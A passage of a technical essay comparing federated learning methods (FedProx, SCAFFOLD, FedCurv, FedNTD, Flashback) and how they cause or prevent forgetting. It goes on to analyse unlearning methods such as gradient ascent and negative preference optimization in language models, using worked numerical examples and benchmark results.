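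The step size may have favored FedProx too. Li, Sahu and colleagues chose it to suit FedAvg with one local epoch, then kept it for the runs with 20 epochs. A smaller step reduces drift, as it did for clients A and B, so retuning might have removed some of FedAvg's instability. The best μ was 1 on three of the five datasets, 0.01 on another and 0.001 on the last. Since that is a wide range to search, the team also tried raising μ by 0.1 whenever the loss rose and lowering it by 0.1 after the loss fell five times in a row. This rule worked well on their synthetic data.

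Karimireddy and colleagues divided EMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters, among 100 clients, sampled 20 of them each round, and counted the rounds a linear classifier needed to reach 50 percent accuracy. With the data sorted by label and one local epoch per round, SCAFFOLD took 77 rounds, FedAvg took 258, and gradient descent without local steps took 317. With 20 local epochs, SCAFFOLD took 266 rounds, and FedAvg had not reached 50 percent after 1,000.

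Much of this advantage depends on the extreme split. When a tenth of each client's data was a random sample of the whole, FedAvg with 20 epochs needed only 18 rounds, and SCAFFOLD needed 11. When a small neural network was trained on the fully sorted data, SCAFFOLD reached a best accuracy of 80.1 percent within 1,000 rounds, and FedAvg reached 78.7 percent.

FedProx was the slowest of the methods with local training in these tests, and on the sorted data it did not reach 50 percent within 1,000 rounds. But Karimireddy and colleagues fixed μ at 1 instead of tuning it, which would severely restrict the clients' local updates in a setting where the best value is 0.001.

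### Independent comparisons

*Federated Learning on Non-IID Data Silos* (Li, Diao and colleagues, 2021) made a broader comparison of FedAvg, FedProx, SCAFFOLD and another method on nine datasets, usually with ten clients that all took part in every round. No algorithm was best in every setting. FedProx was usually best when the clients' labels or quantities of data differed, and SCAFFOLD was usually best when their features differed. In many settings, though, all the improvements over FedAvg were below one percentage point.

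FedProx had a clear lead in the hardest case, where each client held a single class. Elsewhere its training curves often nearly coincided with FedAvg's. Li, Diao and colleagues explain that the best μ was always small, so the proximal term had little influence. They also reported the best of four values of μ, which gave FedProx four chances to beat FedAvg in each setting. FedProx was also slower, taking 133 seconds per round on handwritten digits compared with FedAvg's 73.

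SCAFFOLD was less predictable. On CIFAR-10 with skewed labels, it reached 69.8 percent accuracy, compared with 68.2 for FedAvg. On forest-cover data, where clients differed only in how many records they held, it averaged 63.2 percent with a standard deviation of about 21 points, while FedAvg reached 88.1. With one class per client on CIFAR-10, it did not improve as training went on. It is unclear whether the 1.6-point gain under label skew came from correcting for client differences, because SCAFFOLD also beat FedAvg by 1.1 points when every client's data had the same distribution.

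The same caution applies to the stronger results of FedDyn, a related method that combines a proximal term with a correction that carries over between rounds. Yashwanth and colleagues trained on CIFAR-100 with 100 clients, sampling about ten per round. Under the stronger of two label skews, FedAvg reached 38.7 percent accuracy, FedProx 37.8 and FedDyn 47.3. But FedDyn led FedAvg by even more on IID data, 48.9 percent to 37.7. FedAvg did no worse with skewed labels than without them, so label skew does not explain its lower accuracy. On CIFAR-10, FedProx and FedAvg were within 0.2 points of each other at every level of skew.

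In recent applied tests, the effect of FedProx ranges from none to very large. *FedXCrop* (2026) trained a classifier to identify crop diseases from leaf images at three levels of label skew. With μ = 0.001, FedProx changed accuracy by +0.10, +0.09 and −0.08 percentage points. At the strongest skew, μ = 0.1 reduced accuracy from 98.08 to 97.40 percent, a statistically significant loss. All clients took part in each round and trained for one epoch, so they probably drifted too little for the proximal term to help, and the larger μ mainly slowed their training.

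In *Federated Proximal Optimization for Privacy-Preserving Heart Disease Prediction* (2026), FedProx averaged 85.00 percent over 50 runs with simulated hospitals, compared with 84.58 percent for FedAvg. The study presents this as support for the proximal term, but the difference is under two standard errors if the runs were independent. FedAvg also outperformed centralized training (83.33 percent), so there is little sign that drift caused damage for FedProx to repair. FedProx's results did vary slightly less from run to run.

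*A Robust Federated Learning Approach for Combating Attacks Against IoT Systems* (2025) reports a large gain from FedProx in detecting attacks against internet-connected devices. FedAvg stayed at 28.88 percent accuracy, and its loss fluctuated wildly. FedProx reached 58.46 percent with μ = 0.01 and 71.88 percent with μ = 0.04, while SCAFFOLD reached only 18.78 percent.

These results are more consistent than they look. FedProx helps a great deal when FedAvg is unstable or fails, as with the attack data, the single-class clients and some of the original experiments. Where FedAvg already trains smoothly, the proximal term has little instability to prevent. However, *FedPBS* (2026) notes that FedProx still struggles when clients' distributions do not overlap at all, and that a badly chosen μ can itself impede learning or cause instability.

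### What both methods take for granted

FedProx and SCAFFOLD minimize f, the weighted sum of the client losses, but they don't help decide whether f is worth minimizing. Li, Sahu and colleagues say that fitting one global model would be unwise if the clients' data were entirely unrelated. Li, Diao and colleagues leave out clients that label the same inputs differently, because most federated research assumes a common relationship between inputs and labels. The two hospitals with opposite guidelines would be such clients.

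Both methods also need f to be bounded below. The number of rounds in FedProx's guarantee is proportional to f(w_0) − f*, the gap between the starting loss and the lowest possible loss, and SCAFFOLD's proofs also assume a lower bound. If A's loss were −3w² instead, the summed loss would be −w² − 4w + 2, which falls without limit in both directions. The two gradients cancel at w = −2, so SCAFFOLD's clients would stay there if they started there, but this is the summed loss's maximum, and the slightest disturbance would move training away from it. A proximal term with μ above 6 would give A's local problem a solution in every round, but the anchor would then move to the new average, and the model would still diverge, only more slowly.

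A less obvious assumption is that clients should stay near the current global model. FedProx makes this explicit by penalizing distance from that model equally in every direction, even for parameters the client needs to change. When training starts from random parameters, the initial global model contains nothing worth preserving, so the penalty can only help by keeping the clients close to one another.

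SCAFFOLD also depends on the global model, but through gradients that clients measured near it. The correction c − c_k stays accurate only while the difference between the client's gradient and the average gradient stays the same. The gradients of clients A and B differ by 4 at w = 0 but only by 1.6 at w = 0.8. A correction measured at one point is therefore wrong at the other, so the local steps must be small or the control variates recent.

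Control variates become outdated when few clients take part in each round. A client that isn't sampled keeps its old c_k, so if the server samples a tenth of the clients each round, a typical c_k dates from a model several rounds old. Li, Sahu and colleagues had a related problem when they added a gradient correction to the proximal term and estimated the average gradient from 10 of 30 clients. On non-IID data, the combination converged poorly and did worse than FedProx alone. Sampling more clients helped somewhat, but training remained unstable.

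## Forgetting during ordinary federated training

The fourth premise of the ICML argument is that catastrophic forgetting is not a central concern in standard federated learning. In *Quantifying Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Federated Learning*, Dupuy, Majmudar and colleagues likewise call forgetting "an issue not encountered with vanilla FL". They study it in continual federated learning, where the clients' data change over time and a device cannot store everything it has seen.

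### Clients whose data change

Dupuy and colleagues measure forgetting by comparing the current model w with a set C of earlier models on some test data X:

FgT(X, C, w) = L(X, w) − min L(X, w′) over all w′ in C.

A positive score means that at least one earlier model did better on X than the current model does.

In one study, researchers trained a language model to fill in missing words in 50 weeks of transcribed requests to Amazon's Alexa from 10,000 devices. They divided the data into ten consecutive time windows and trained on them in order. When each device used only its newest data, the final model's forgetting score was about 0.45 higher on test data from the first window than on data from the last. When each device also kept 100 old examples and mixed them with the new ones, a technique called replay, the difference fell to about 0.2. With the two best ways of choosing those examples,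 the final model outperformed one trained on all ten windows at once. Keeping 1,000 examples worked less well because old data then outnumbered new data on most devices.

The team also tried penalizing the squared distance from the previous window's model. This penalty did worse than replaying 100 examples, even though it required each device to store about 100 million parameters.

The experiment shows that changing data cause forgetting, but it does not rule out forgetting when the data are fixed. Dupuy and colleagues used the model trained on all the data as a performance benchmark and did not track what it forgot from one round to the next.

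### Clients that lack some classes

Other researchers describe client drift as a kind of forgetting. A classifier gives each class a score and converts the scores into probabilities. With the usual loss, a gradient step on a picture of a frog raises the frog score and lowers every other score in proportion to the probability the model gave that class. If a client has only pictures of frogs, none of its training examples raise the truck score.

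Averaging the clients' updates can undo this forgetting. Suppose ten clients each hold a different class, and the model starts by giving every class a probability of 0.1. One training step of size η on the client that holds frogs raises the constant that the model adds to the frog score by 0.9η and lowers the constant for every other class by 0.1η. If every client takes one such step and the server averages all ten updates, the changes cancel. But if the server samples only five clients, the average raises the constants for their five classes by 0.1η and lowers the other five by 0.1η.

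### Elastic weight consolidation and FedCurv

An early attempt to treat drift as forgetting borrowed its method from continual learning. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, considered a network that has learned task A and must now learn task B without A's data. Their method, elastic weight consolidation, minimizes

L_B(θ) + Σ_i (λ/2) I_i (θ_i − a_i)²,

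where a_i is the value of parameter i after task A, and I_i estimates how important that parameter is to A. The importance comes from the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix, which can be computed from gradients alone. Near a minimum it approximates the curvature of A's loss, so the penalty is roughly a copy of that loss, made without A's data.

A two-parameter example shows why the weighting matters. Let A's loss be 2θ₁², which does not depend on θ₂, and suppose training on A ended at (0, 0). Let B's loss be ½(θ₁ − 1)² + ½(θ₂ − 1)². The importances are 4 and 0, so with λ = 1 the method ends at (0.2, 1). A penalty of strength 4 on both parameters ends at (0.2, 0.2). A's loss is 0.08 either way, but B's is 0.32 with the weighted penalty and 0.64 with the uniform one, because the uniform penalty also pulls θ₂ toward 0, even though θ₂ has no effect on A's loss.

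Kirkpatrick and colleagues found the same thing when they trained a network to read handwritten digits whose pixels were shuffled differently for each task. With a uniform penalty, the network retained more of the first task but could not learn the second properly. With the weighted penalty, it did well on both. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) replicated the work in a paper also titled *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, and confirmed that the method greatly reduces forgetting but makes the network slightly worse at learning new tasks.

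Shoham, Avidor and colleagues (2019), in *Overcoming Forgetting in Federated Learning on Non-IID Data*, treated each client as a task. In their algorithm, FedCurv, client s minimizes

F_s(θ) + λ Σ_{j≠s} Σ_i I_{j,i} (θ_i − θ_{j,i})²,

where θ_j holds the parameters that client j reached in the previous round. Each round has three steps.

1. The server sends out the averaged model, along with two sums over all clients: their importances, and their importances multiplied by their parameters.
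2. Each client subtracts its own share from the two sums, which gives it the penalty for all the other clients, and then trains.
3. It sends back its new parameters, its new importances and the product of the two.

FedProx pulls every parameter equally toward the last global model. FedCurv instead pulls each parameter toward the values other clients reached, and hardest toward those of the clients that depend on that parameter most. This requires every message to contain three sets of numbers instead of one.

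Clients A and B from the earlier sections, with curvatures 1 and 4 and a shared optimum of 0.8, show both the appeal of this and a flaw. Suppose they train to convergence each round, with λ = ½. After a first round without penalties, A is at 0 and B at 1. In the next round, each client's penalty is an exact copy of the other's loss, so both move to 0.8. But the anchors are now also at 0.8, which is neither client's own optimum, so the penalties are no longer exact copies. Training settles with A at 0.762 and B at 0.952, and their average of 0.857 is not exact but is much closer to 0.8 than FedAvg's 0.5.

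Shoham and colleagues tested FedCurv on handwritten digits divided among 96 simulated devices, most with about two digits each. With 50 local epochs per round, FedCurv reached 95 percent accuracy in 38 rounds, FedAvg in 76 and FedProx in 140. The team had tuned the FedCurv and FedProx penalties for 90 percent accuracy, which FedProx reached before FedAvg, so a weaker FedProx penalty might have done better at 95. With ten local epochs, the three were close, at 99, 106 and 115 rounds. The team did not measure how much any class was forgotten.

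### FedNTD and forgetting by class

In *Preservation of the Global Knowledge by Not-True Distillation in Federated Learning*, Lee, Jeong and colleagues (2021) measured forgetting during federated training. They divided CIFAR-10 among 100 clients, sampled ten per round, and tested each client's model on two mixtures of classes. The first matched the client's own data. The second gave class c the weight (1 − p_c)/9, where p_c is the class's share of the client's data, so for a client with only frogs it contained the other nine classes equally. Local training improved accuracy on the first mixture and sharply reduced it on the second. The averaged model also got worse on the second mixture, so averaging did not fully restore the lost accuracy.

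Their remedy, FedNTD, has the client keep a frozen copy of the global model it received. For each training image, both models score every class. The client drops the true class's score from each set and converts the remaining scores into probabilities. It then adds the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' probabilities to its loss, weighted by β.

Suppose the global model assigns an image of a frog probabilities of 60 percent frog, 30 percent cat and 10 percent truck. Excluding frog and rescaling the rest gives 75 percent cat and 25 percent truck. If local training moves the client's model to 98, 1 and 1 percent, its rescaled split is 50–50, and the divergence from the global model's split is about 0.13. If local training moves it to 98, 1.5 and 0.5 percent, the split is still 75–25 and the divergence is zero. The client's probability for frog can therefore rise arbitrarily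 close to 100 percent without causing any divergence, as long as cat stays three times as likely as truck.

Lee and colleagues connect this to drift through the ratio used earlier to measure how much the clients' gradients differ. If the gradients for different classes are equally long and at right angles, the ratio is 10 for ten clients with one class each. It falls to 2.8 if each client adds the average gradient of its nine missing classes. But a client has no images of those classes, so FedNTD can only approximate this addition using the global model's predictions on the images the client does have.

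Lee and colleagues scored forgetting over a whole run by taking each class's highest accuracy in any earlier round, subtracting its final accuracy, and averaging over the classes. In the experiments shown in the table, the CIFAR-10 images are sorted by label and cut into blocks, and each client gets either two blocks or ten.

| Method | Accuracy, 2 blocks | Forgetting, 2 blocks | Accuracy, 10 blocks | Forgetting, 10 blocks |
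|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 40.1% | 59 points | 64.9% | 26 points |
| FedProx | 41.5% | 57 points | 64.7% | 25 points |
| FedCurv | 44.5% | 53 points | 62.2% | 27 points |
| SCAFFOLD | 44.6% | 53 points | 69.0% | 16 points |
| FedNTD | 52.6% | 43 points | 68.6% | 15 points |

Lee and colleagues note that accuracy improves as forgetting falls, but this is partly arithmetic. The CIFAR-10 test classes are equally large, so final accuracy plus forgetting equals the average of the classes' peak accuracies. With two blocks, FedAvg's average peak is about 99 percent, far above what this network could achieve on all ten classes at once. A model can reach 99 percent on a single class, such as frogs, by assigning almost every image to it. Much of the "forgetting" is therefore probably a change in which classes the model over-predicts, rather than the loss of something it had properly learned.

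Another of their measurements avoids this problem by recording which class activated each neuron most strongly and checking whether that class changed from one global model to the next. In one of the last layers, with two blocks per client, 61 percent of neurons kept the same class under FedAvg and 84 percent under FedNTD. With IID clients, the figure for FedAvg was 90 percent. Skewed data seem to disrupt what the network has learned, and FedNTD prevents much of the disruption.

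### What averaging loses and what it saves

Aljahdali, Abdelmoniem and colleagues (2024), in *Flashback*, argue that averaging the clients' models also causes forgetting. This can happen even in a model with two parameters, a and b, that outputs a·b·x. If one client has a = b = 1 and another has a = b = −1, both models return x, but the averaged model has a = b = 0 and always returns zero. Such an extreme mismatch is unlikely in a real round because clients start from the same parameters, but Aljahdali and colleagues did find classes on which the averaged model was worse than the clients' models.

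One way to measure forgetting is to add up the drops in each class's accuracy from one round to the next, ignoring any gains, and divide by the number of classes. If one of two classes falls from 80 to 20 percent while the other rises from 20 to 80, average accuracy does not change, but the round's forgetting is 30 points.

Flashback uses distillation, in which one model learns to imitate others, both on the clients and on the server after averaging. It gives each model more weight on the classes that model has trained on more often. On skewed CIFAR-10 data, Flashback came within 5 percent of the target accuracy (48.2 percent) in 10 rounds. FedNTD took 112 rounds, and FedAvg and FedProx never reached that level. Distillation only on the clients, or only on the server, worked much less well. Flashback needs a small labeled public dataset, but fine-tuning FedAvg on the same data after each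 round eventually made its accuracy collapse.

Averaging still causes less forgetting than training on one client after another. *Data Heterogeneity and Forgotten Labels in Split Federated Learning* (Tirana, Tsigkari and colleagues, 2025) studies a system in which clients train the first layers of a network and average them, while a server trains the remaining layers on each client's output in turn. The clients' data never change, yet the model does best on the labels of the clients the server processed last. On CIFAR-10, with one label making up 80 percent of each client's data, overall accuracy was 35 percent, and accuracy on each label ended an average of 56 points below its peak. When all the layers were averaged instead, overall accuracy was 55 percent and the average drop was 14 points.

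### When both kinds of change occur

*FlashbackCL* (Ojewale, Chis and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes spatial forgetting, caused by differences between clients, from temporal forgetting, caused by changes in the data over time. This distinction resolves most of the apparent conflict between Dupuy and Lee, who studied different kinds of forgetting.

Temporal forgetting can be severe. Ojewale and colleagues trained on the ten CIFAR-10 classes two at a time, for 40 rounds each, and FedAvg finished at 15.7 percent accuracy. Letting clients replay a random sample of their old images raised this to 37.4 percent, and their full method, which adds distillation and keeps the stored classes balanced, reached 56.6 percent. In similar tests on CIFAR-100, FedProx did no better than FedAvg. One would expect this because FedProx's anchor moves every round, but both methods stayed below 6 percent accuracy,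 so the tests could hardly have revealed a difference.

*MLFCIL* (2026) argues that differences between clients can worsen temporal forgetting in satellite networks. *Lifecycle-Aware Federated Continual Learning in Mobile Autonomous Systems* (2026) examined where in the model forgetting occurs, using images of Martian terrain divided among 30 simulated rovers. It replaced layers one group at a time and attributed 87.1 percent of the forgetting to the final part of the model, which assigns the terrain classes. This is consistent with the account that clients lower the scores of classes missing from their own data.

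Protection against forgetting did not always help when the data did not change over time. In this setting, Ojewale and colleagues found that plain FedAvg reached 30.8 percent on CIFAR-100, compared with 26.5 percent for FlashbackCL and 23.0 percent for Flashback.

### Whether the fourth premise holds

Federated models forget even when no client's data change, so the premise is wrong about what happens inside them. It is only partly right about the field. Most federated research talks about drift, but Shoham and colleagues were already treating it as forgetting in 2019. Lee and colleagues suggested that forgetting "could be the bottleneck of federated learning", and the ICML paper makes almost exactly the same claim about unlearning.

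In federated learning, unlike in unlearning, none of the knowledge loss is intended. *Forget to Generalize* (2026) is a partial exception. It deliberately resets parts of the model from time to time and reports better results on non-IID data, but the resets are meant to remove the model's specialization to particular clients, not its knowledge of any class. The loss is also often temporary, because a class the model forgets in one round is still in some client's data, and the model can relearn it when that client next takes part.

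This protection covers only what some client still holds, because averaging cannot restore an ability that every client has lost. A pretrained model may have general abilities that no client's data exercise, and *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting with Adaptive Transformer Block Expansion in Federated Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that federated fine-tuning erodes such abilities more than centralized fine-tuning does.

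Unlearning can also use replay, since training on the retain set is a form of it. However, a federated system can restore anything it has lost without undermining the goal of its training, whereas further training after unlearning can also restore knowledge of the forget set, as it did in Xu and colleagues' Yi-6B model.

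## How raising one loss and lowering another damages a model

Suppose client A asks for its data to be deleted. The original model is at w = 0.8, where the average of A's loss, ½w², and client B's loss, 2(w − 1)², is lowest. Retraining on B's data alone would put the model at w = 1, so unlearning should increase w by 0.2 and stop.

A common unlearning objective lowers the loss on the retain set and raises the loss on the forget set:

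L(θ) = L_R(θ) − λL_F(θ).

Here L_R and L_F are the ordinary training losses on the two sets, and λ is the weight on forgetting. The method with both terms is usually called gradient difference, or descent-ascent. Dropping L_R leaves plain gradient ascent.

### Deleting client A's data

For the two clients, the objective is 2(w − 1)² − (λ/2)w². Its gradient is 4(w − 1) − λw, which is zero at

w = 4/(4 − λ).

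| Weight λ | Lowest point | A's loss (forget) | B's loss (retain) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.800 | 0.320 | 0.080 |
| 0 (retrained model) | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.143 | 0.653 | 0.041 |
| 1 | 1.333 | 0.889 | 0.222 |
| 2 | 2.000 | 2.000 | 2.000 |
| 3 | 4.000 | 8.000 | 18.000 |
| 4 or more | none | – | – |

Every positive λ overshoots the retrained model at w = 1, because B's gradient is zero there but A's is not, so the ascent term keeps increasing w. With λ = 1, B's loss ends at 0.222, almost three times its value before deletion. For λ between ⅔ and 4, the objective's minimum is further from the retrained model than the original model was. At λ = 4 the objective becomes 2 − 4w, a straight line with no minimum, and for larger λ it curves downward. The loss of −3w² on which both FedProx and SCAFFOLD failed earlier is the ascent term at λ = 6.

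Setting λ to zero, which removes the ascent term, gives exactly the right answer here because B's loss has a single minimum. In a large network, many different parameter settings fit the retain set about equally well, and the original model is already close to one of them. Training on the retain set alone may then barely move the model and leave the influence of the forget set in place. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Can It Be?*, say researchers began to raise the forget loss because retain-set training alone was inadequate. They add that a weighted sum of the two losses guarantees no particular result on either one.

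Stopping early would prevent the damage in this example, but knowing when to stop requires knowing that A's loss should end at 0.5, a value that comes from the retrained model. With λ = 1 and a step size of 0.1, descent on the combined objective moves w from 0.8 to 0.96, 1.072, 1.150 and 1.205. Both terms push w in the same direction until it reaches 1, and all the harm comes from continuing past that point.

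### When every step is a mistake

*Ascent Fails to Forget* (Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues, 2025) shows that in some problems no stopping point helps. Its simplest case has one weight, w, and examples that all have the same loss, e^(−w). A small penalty, (r/2)w², keeps the weight finite. Deleting some of these examples leaves the average loss unchanged, so the original and retrained models are identical. With r = 0.01, both have w = 3.39.

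Gradient difference with λ = 1 subtracts e^(−w) from e^(−w), which leaves only the penalty. The penalty is smallest at w = 0, where the classifier cannot tell the classes apart. The deletion request required no change to the model, so every step makes it worse. A weaker penalty widens the gap between gradient difference and retraining. With r = 0.0001, the retrained model is at w = 7.23, but gradient difference still ends at w = 0. For a broader class of logistic regression problems, Mavrothalassitis and colleagues prove that the retrained model and the descent-ascent solution lie on opposite sides of the original model.

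Raising the loss on the forget set while lowering it on the retain set damages the model because the two sets overlap, and a forget set chosen at random always overlaps with the retain set. For such a set F, the probability that the retrained model's accuracy on F differs from its accuracy on new data by ε or more is provably at most 2exp(−2|F|ε²). With 5,000 deleted images, a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training set, the chance of a gap of at least three percentage points is less than 1 in 4,000. Gradient ascent that pushes accuracy on F far below test accuracy therefore almost certainly takes it below the retrained model's accuracy.

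To check this on real networks, Mavrothalassitis and colleagues compared the predictions of 100 unlearned CIFAR-10 classifiers with those of 100 retrained ones, for several forget sets and many settings of each method. Most settings of gradient ascent and descent-ascent either left the model nearly unchanged or broke it. When the forget set was ten random images, some gradient ascent runs seemed to succeed, but finding them required choosing the learning rate and stopping time after seeing how close each run came to the retrained models. For one other forget set, which contained 0.2 percent of the data, some descent-ascent runs worked without breaking the model and used about a quarter of the computation of full retraining.

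Language models can be just as sensitive to the learning rate. Xu and colleagues used gradient difference to handle a hundred unlearning requests on Yi-6B. At a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶, accuracy barely changed, ending at 78.8 percent on the forget set and 65.5 percent on the retain set. At 5 × 10⁻⁶, both accuracies fell below 4 percent. Any useful learning rate would lie between these two values, which most people would consider close.

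### Why ascent on cross-entropy loss does not end

The runaway cases above used parabolas, which grow quickly, but the same can happen with the cross-entropy loss used in language models, because it has no upper limit. Cross-entropy is the −ln p of the hospital example, with p now standing for the probability of the correct answer. It is 4.6 at p = 0.01 and 9.2 at p = 0.0001, and every further division of p by 100 adds another 4.6.

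The size of the steps matters as much as the missing limit. As in the frog example, a descent step raises the correct answer's score by η(1 − p), so the steps shrink as p approaches 1. At p = 0.99 the step is 0.01η. An ascent step lowers the score by the same η(1 − p), so the steps are largest on examples the model no longer gets right. At p = 0.01 the step is 0.99η.

Adding the retain loss does not necessarily stop this. If the network can keep lowering p on the forget set while the retain loss stays bounded, the combined objective falls without limit for any positive λ. The weights keep changing as it falls, which can damage other abilities that depend on them, because the retain loss protects only the abilities that its examples exercise.

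### Negative preference optimization

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, blamed this constant push for what they called catastrophic collapse, in which a model's general usefulness quickly drops to zero and its output becomes gibberish. Their replacement for gradient ascent, usually shortened to NPO, minimizes

(2/β) · average of ln[1 + (p/p₀)^β]

over the forget set. Here p is the current probability of the answer, p₀ is its probability before unlearning, and β is a positive constant. The loss cannot go below zero. Its gradient equals the gradient ascent direction multiplied, for each example, by

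2p^β / (p^β + p₀^β).

This weight is 1 at the start and shrinks as the model forgets. If β = 1 and an answer has become a hundred times less likely, the weight is about 0.02. With β = 0.1, a common choice, the weight is still 0.77 at that point and reaches 0.02 only when the answer is 10²⁰ times less likely. Because p is the probability of a whole answer, a tenfold drop in the probability of each of 20 words is enough to produce that decrease. As β approaches zero, NPO approaches gradient ascent.

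NPO slows the divergence but doesn't stop it, because its loss keeps falling as p approaches zero. For logistic regression with nearly unrelated forget examples, Zhang and colleagues proved that the distance from the original model grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, and to the logarithm of that number under NPO. Taking ten times as many steps therefore moves the model about ten times as far under gradient ascent, but under NPO it adds only a roughly fixed distance once training has run for a while.

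The 2024 experiments used TOFU, a benchmark with 20 questions about each of 200 fictitious authors. Zhang and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on all the authors and then removed some. They counted forgetting as meaningful if a statistical test could not distinguish the unlearned model's results on the forget set from the retrained model's at the 5 percent level. This is a lenient standard, because a test can fail to find a difference that exists. When they removed 1 percent of the authors, gradient ascent came closest to the retrained model at the sixth step and then got much worse. At 5 percent, only the NPO methods passed the test, and at 10 percent, only NPO with a retain loss passed while preserving most of the model's usefulness. With larger weights on the retain loss, that version also passed at 50 and 90 percent.

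A stronger retain loss also improved forgetting, up to a point. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the retain loss preserves the form of the answers while NPO removes the facts, which brings the model's behavior closer to that of a retrained model.

More recent results are less favorable to NPO. In the Yi-6B experiments, after a hundred requests at the highest learning rate, retain accuracy was 37.9 percent with NPO and zero with gradient ascent. At the lowest rate, NPO's retain accuracy was 64.1 percent, but its accuracy on the forget set had barely fallen, from 78.9 percent to 78.3. NPO avoided total collapse in these runs partly because it forgot less.

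In *DualOptim+*, Zhong and colleagues combined NPO with a retain loss on TOFU, using the 1.3-billion-parameter model Phi-1.5. Utility on the retain set ended between 28 and 32 out of 100 when each step followed the sum of the two gradients, which they call joint updating, and between 48 and 51 when steps alternated between the two losses. When joint updating was used to remove 10 percent of TOFU's fictitious authors, NPO had lower utility than two methods that train the model toward refusals or random guessing. When it was used to remove 1 percent, NPO had higher utility than both.

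### Removing twenty people from Llama 3

Zhong and colleagues' experiment on real people is harder to explain by divergence. They chose 20 people whom Llama 3 had already learned about, asked it 20 questions about each, and used its answers as the forget set. Another 40 people served as neighbors, meaning similar people whose information the model should retain. They used 20 of the neighbors for the retain loss during unlearning and the other 20 to test utility.

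One version trained the model to answer "I don't know". The other, the entropy version, trained it toward evenly spread next-word probabilities. The results below are for joint updates, averaged over three runs.

| Test | Original | "I don't know" targets | Entropy targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about other people | 61.45 | 27.38 | 24.53 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 50.93 | 7.58 | 29.61 |
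| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 55.38 | 46.79 | 43.29 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 37.33 | 33.41 | 25.05 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 64.59 | 62.85 | 63.46 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 76.12 | 74.32 | 62.34 |

Both versions use gradient descent rather than ascent, and neither the refusal loss nor the retain loss can fall below zero. A model could also, in principle, refuse questions about 20 people and answer all others, so the task itself doesn't force a failure. Yet refusal training lowered the model's score by 43 points on TriviaQA and by less than 2 on MMLU.

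The test formats probably explain much of this contrast. MMLU is multiple choice and is usually scored by comparing the probabilities of the listed options, so a refusal is not a possible answer. TriviaQA asks for an answer in the model's own words, and many of its questions look like the ones the model had just learned to refuse. School mathematics problems also need a written answer, but they do not resemble questions about a person. If this explanation is right, most of the facts are still in the model, but the refusals spread to other questions.

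Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had already found, in *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, that the usual retain losses are not enough to keep a model trained on refusals from becoming overly ignorant and refusing questions it should still answer. Two questions about where someone was born may differ only in the name, and making refusals more likely for both is an easy way to lower the forgetting loss. The retain loss counteracts this for the 20 neighbors in its data, but apparently much less for the 20 outside it.

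Refusals cannot explain all of the damage, because ARC-Challenge is also multiple choice and its score fell by almost 9 points. However, the utility score may exaggerate the damage to the model's answers to questions about other people. It is the harmonic mean of six measures, including word overlap with the true answer, the probability of that answer and factual agreement with it. One low value can pull a harmonic mean far below the ordinary average. If five measures are at 80 and one is at 10, the ordinary average is 68 but the harmonic mean is 37.

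With entropy training, the model kept more of its TriviaQA score but lost 14 points on school mathematics and 12 on TruthfulQA. Mathematics may have suffered because one badly chosen word can ruin the rest of a long calculation. In the joint results, average scores on the five general tests were nearly equal, at 44.99 for refusal targets and 44.75 for entropy targets. Entropy targets did slightly worse on questions about other people, and did better on them only with other update schedules. The joint results therefore don't support Zhong and colleagues' argument that refusal targets do more harm because they impose a rigid response, while entropy targets are a softer constraint.

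### How far the opposed losses are to blame

The third premise of the ICML argument is that the opposition between the losses causes the damage. If so, reducing the weight on forgetting should help, as it does for clients A and B. Zhong and colleagues tried this with joint updates and refusal targets on Phi-1.5. When they cut the weight from 1 to 0.1, utility rose from 36.9 to 42.8 and the score for proper refusals fell from 66.5 to 54.5. This gives the premise some support, but a tenfold cut raised utility by only about 6 points. Alternating schedules had reached 48 to 52 on a similar task, although they used the forgetting loss in only one step in six.

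An excessive learning rate does not explain the damage here, because halving the default rate lowered utility from 36.9 to 34.8. Raising the rate to six times the default lowered utility to 28.1, so a high rate can make the damage worse.

The number of parameters that can change seems to matter more. LoRA is a training method that freezes the original weights and learns a small set of additions to them. With refusal targets and joint updates, removing 1 percent of the authors in TOFU from Llama 2 left utility at 38.6 when all the weights could change and at 73.1 with LoRA. Removing 10 percent left it at 57.2 and 64.9. LoRA also produced somewhat less forgetting by the study's main measure, so part of the benefit may come from weaker unlearning. Still, both methods used the same losses, so the 34-point gap at 1 percent suggests that the conflict between the losses does not determine the damage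 by itself.

### Overshooting, collapse and recovery

One kind of damage is over-forgetting, which means doing worse on the forget set than the retrained model would. Client A's loss should rise from 0.32 to 0.5, but with λ = 1 it rises to 0.889. Over-forgetting can happen even when performance on the retain set is unharmed, and it is easy to miss in language models because a retrained model still answers questions about things it never saw. Yuan and colleagues found that a TOFU model trained without the forget set gave answers about the missing authors that still overlapped with the true ones by about 41 percent on a standard measure of shared wording. GPT-4o, which they used as a judge, classed 74 percent of the answers as hallucinations, meaning plausible but wrong.

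Some evaluation metrics give higher scores to models that over-forget. Zhong and colleagues use one that rises as answers diverge from the truth. It gave a string of repeated word fragments about 95 out of 100 and a polite refusal about 70, so they added a separate score for refusals.

Whether unlearning appears to harm performance on the retain set depends on which model is used as the baseline. Chen and colleagues use "collateral forgetting" for any decline on the retain set that results from better forgetting, and reserve "catastrophic forgetting" for a model considerably worse than the retrained one. For client B, λ = 0.5 gives a loss of 0.041, which is better than the original model's 0.08 but worse than the retrained model's zero, so the damage appears only in comparison with the retrained model.

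Total collapse is more severe. The model loses its performance on both the forget set and the retain set, and often its ability to produce fluent language. Since accuracy alone cannot distinguish a permanent collapse from a temporary one, Xu and colleagues also measured how far a model's activations had moved. They fed the original and unlearned models the same inputs, recorded the activations in each layer, and plotted both sets on the two directions along which the original model's activations varied most. Drift is the average shift across layers. The table shows the results for gradient ascent on Yi-6B after a hundred requests, using inputs from the retain set. The original model's retain accuracy was 65.5 percent.

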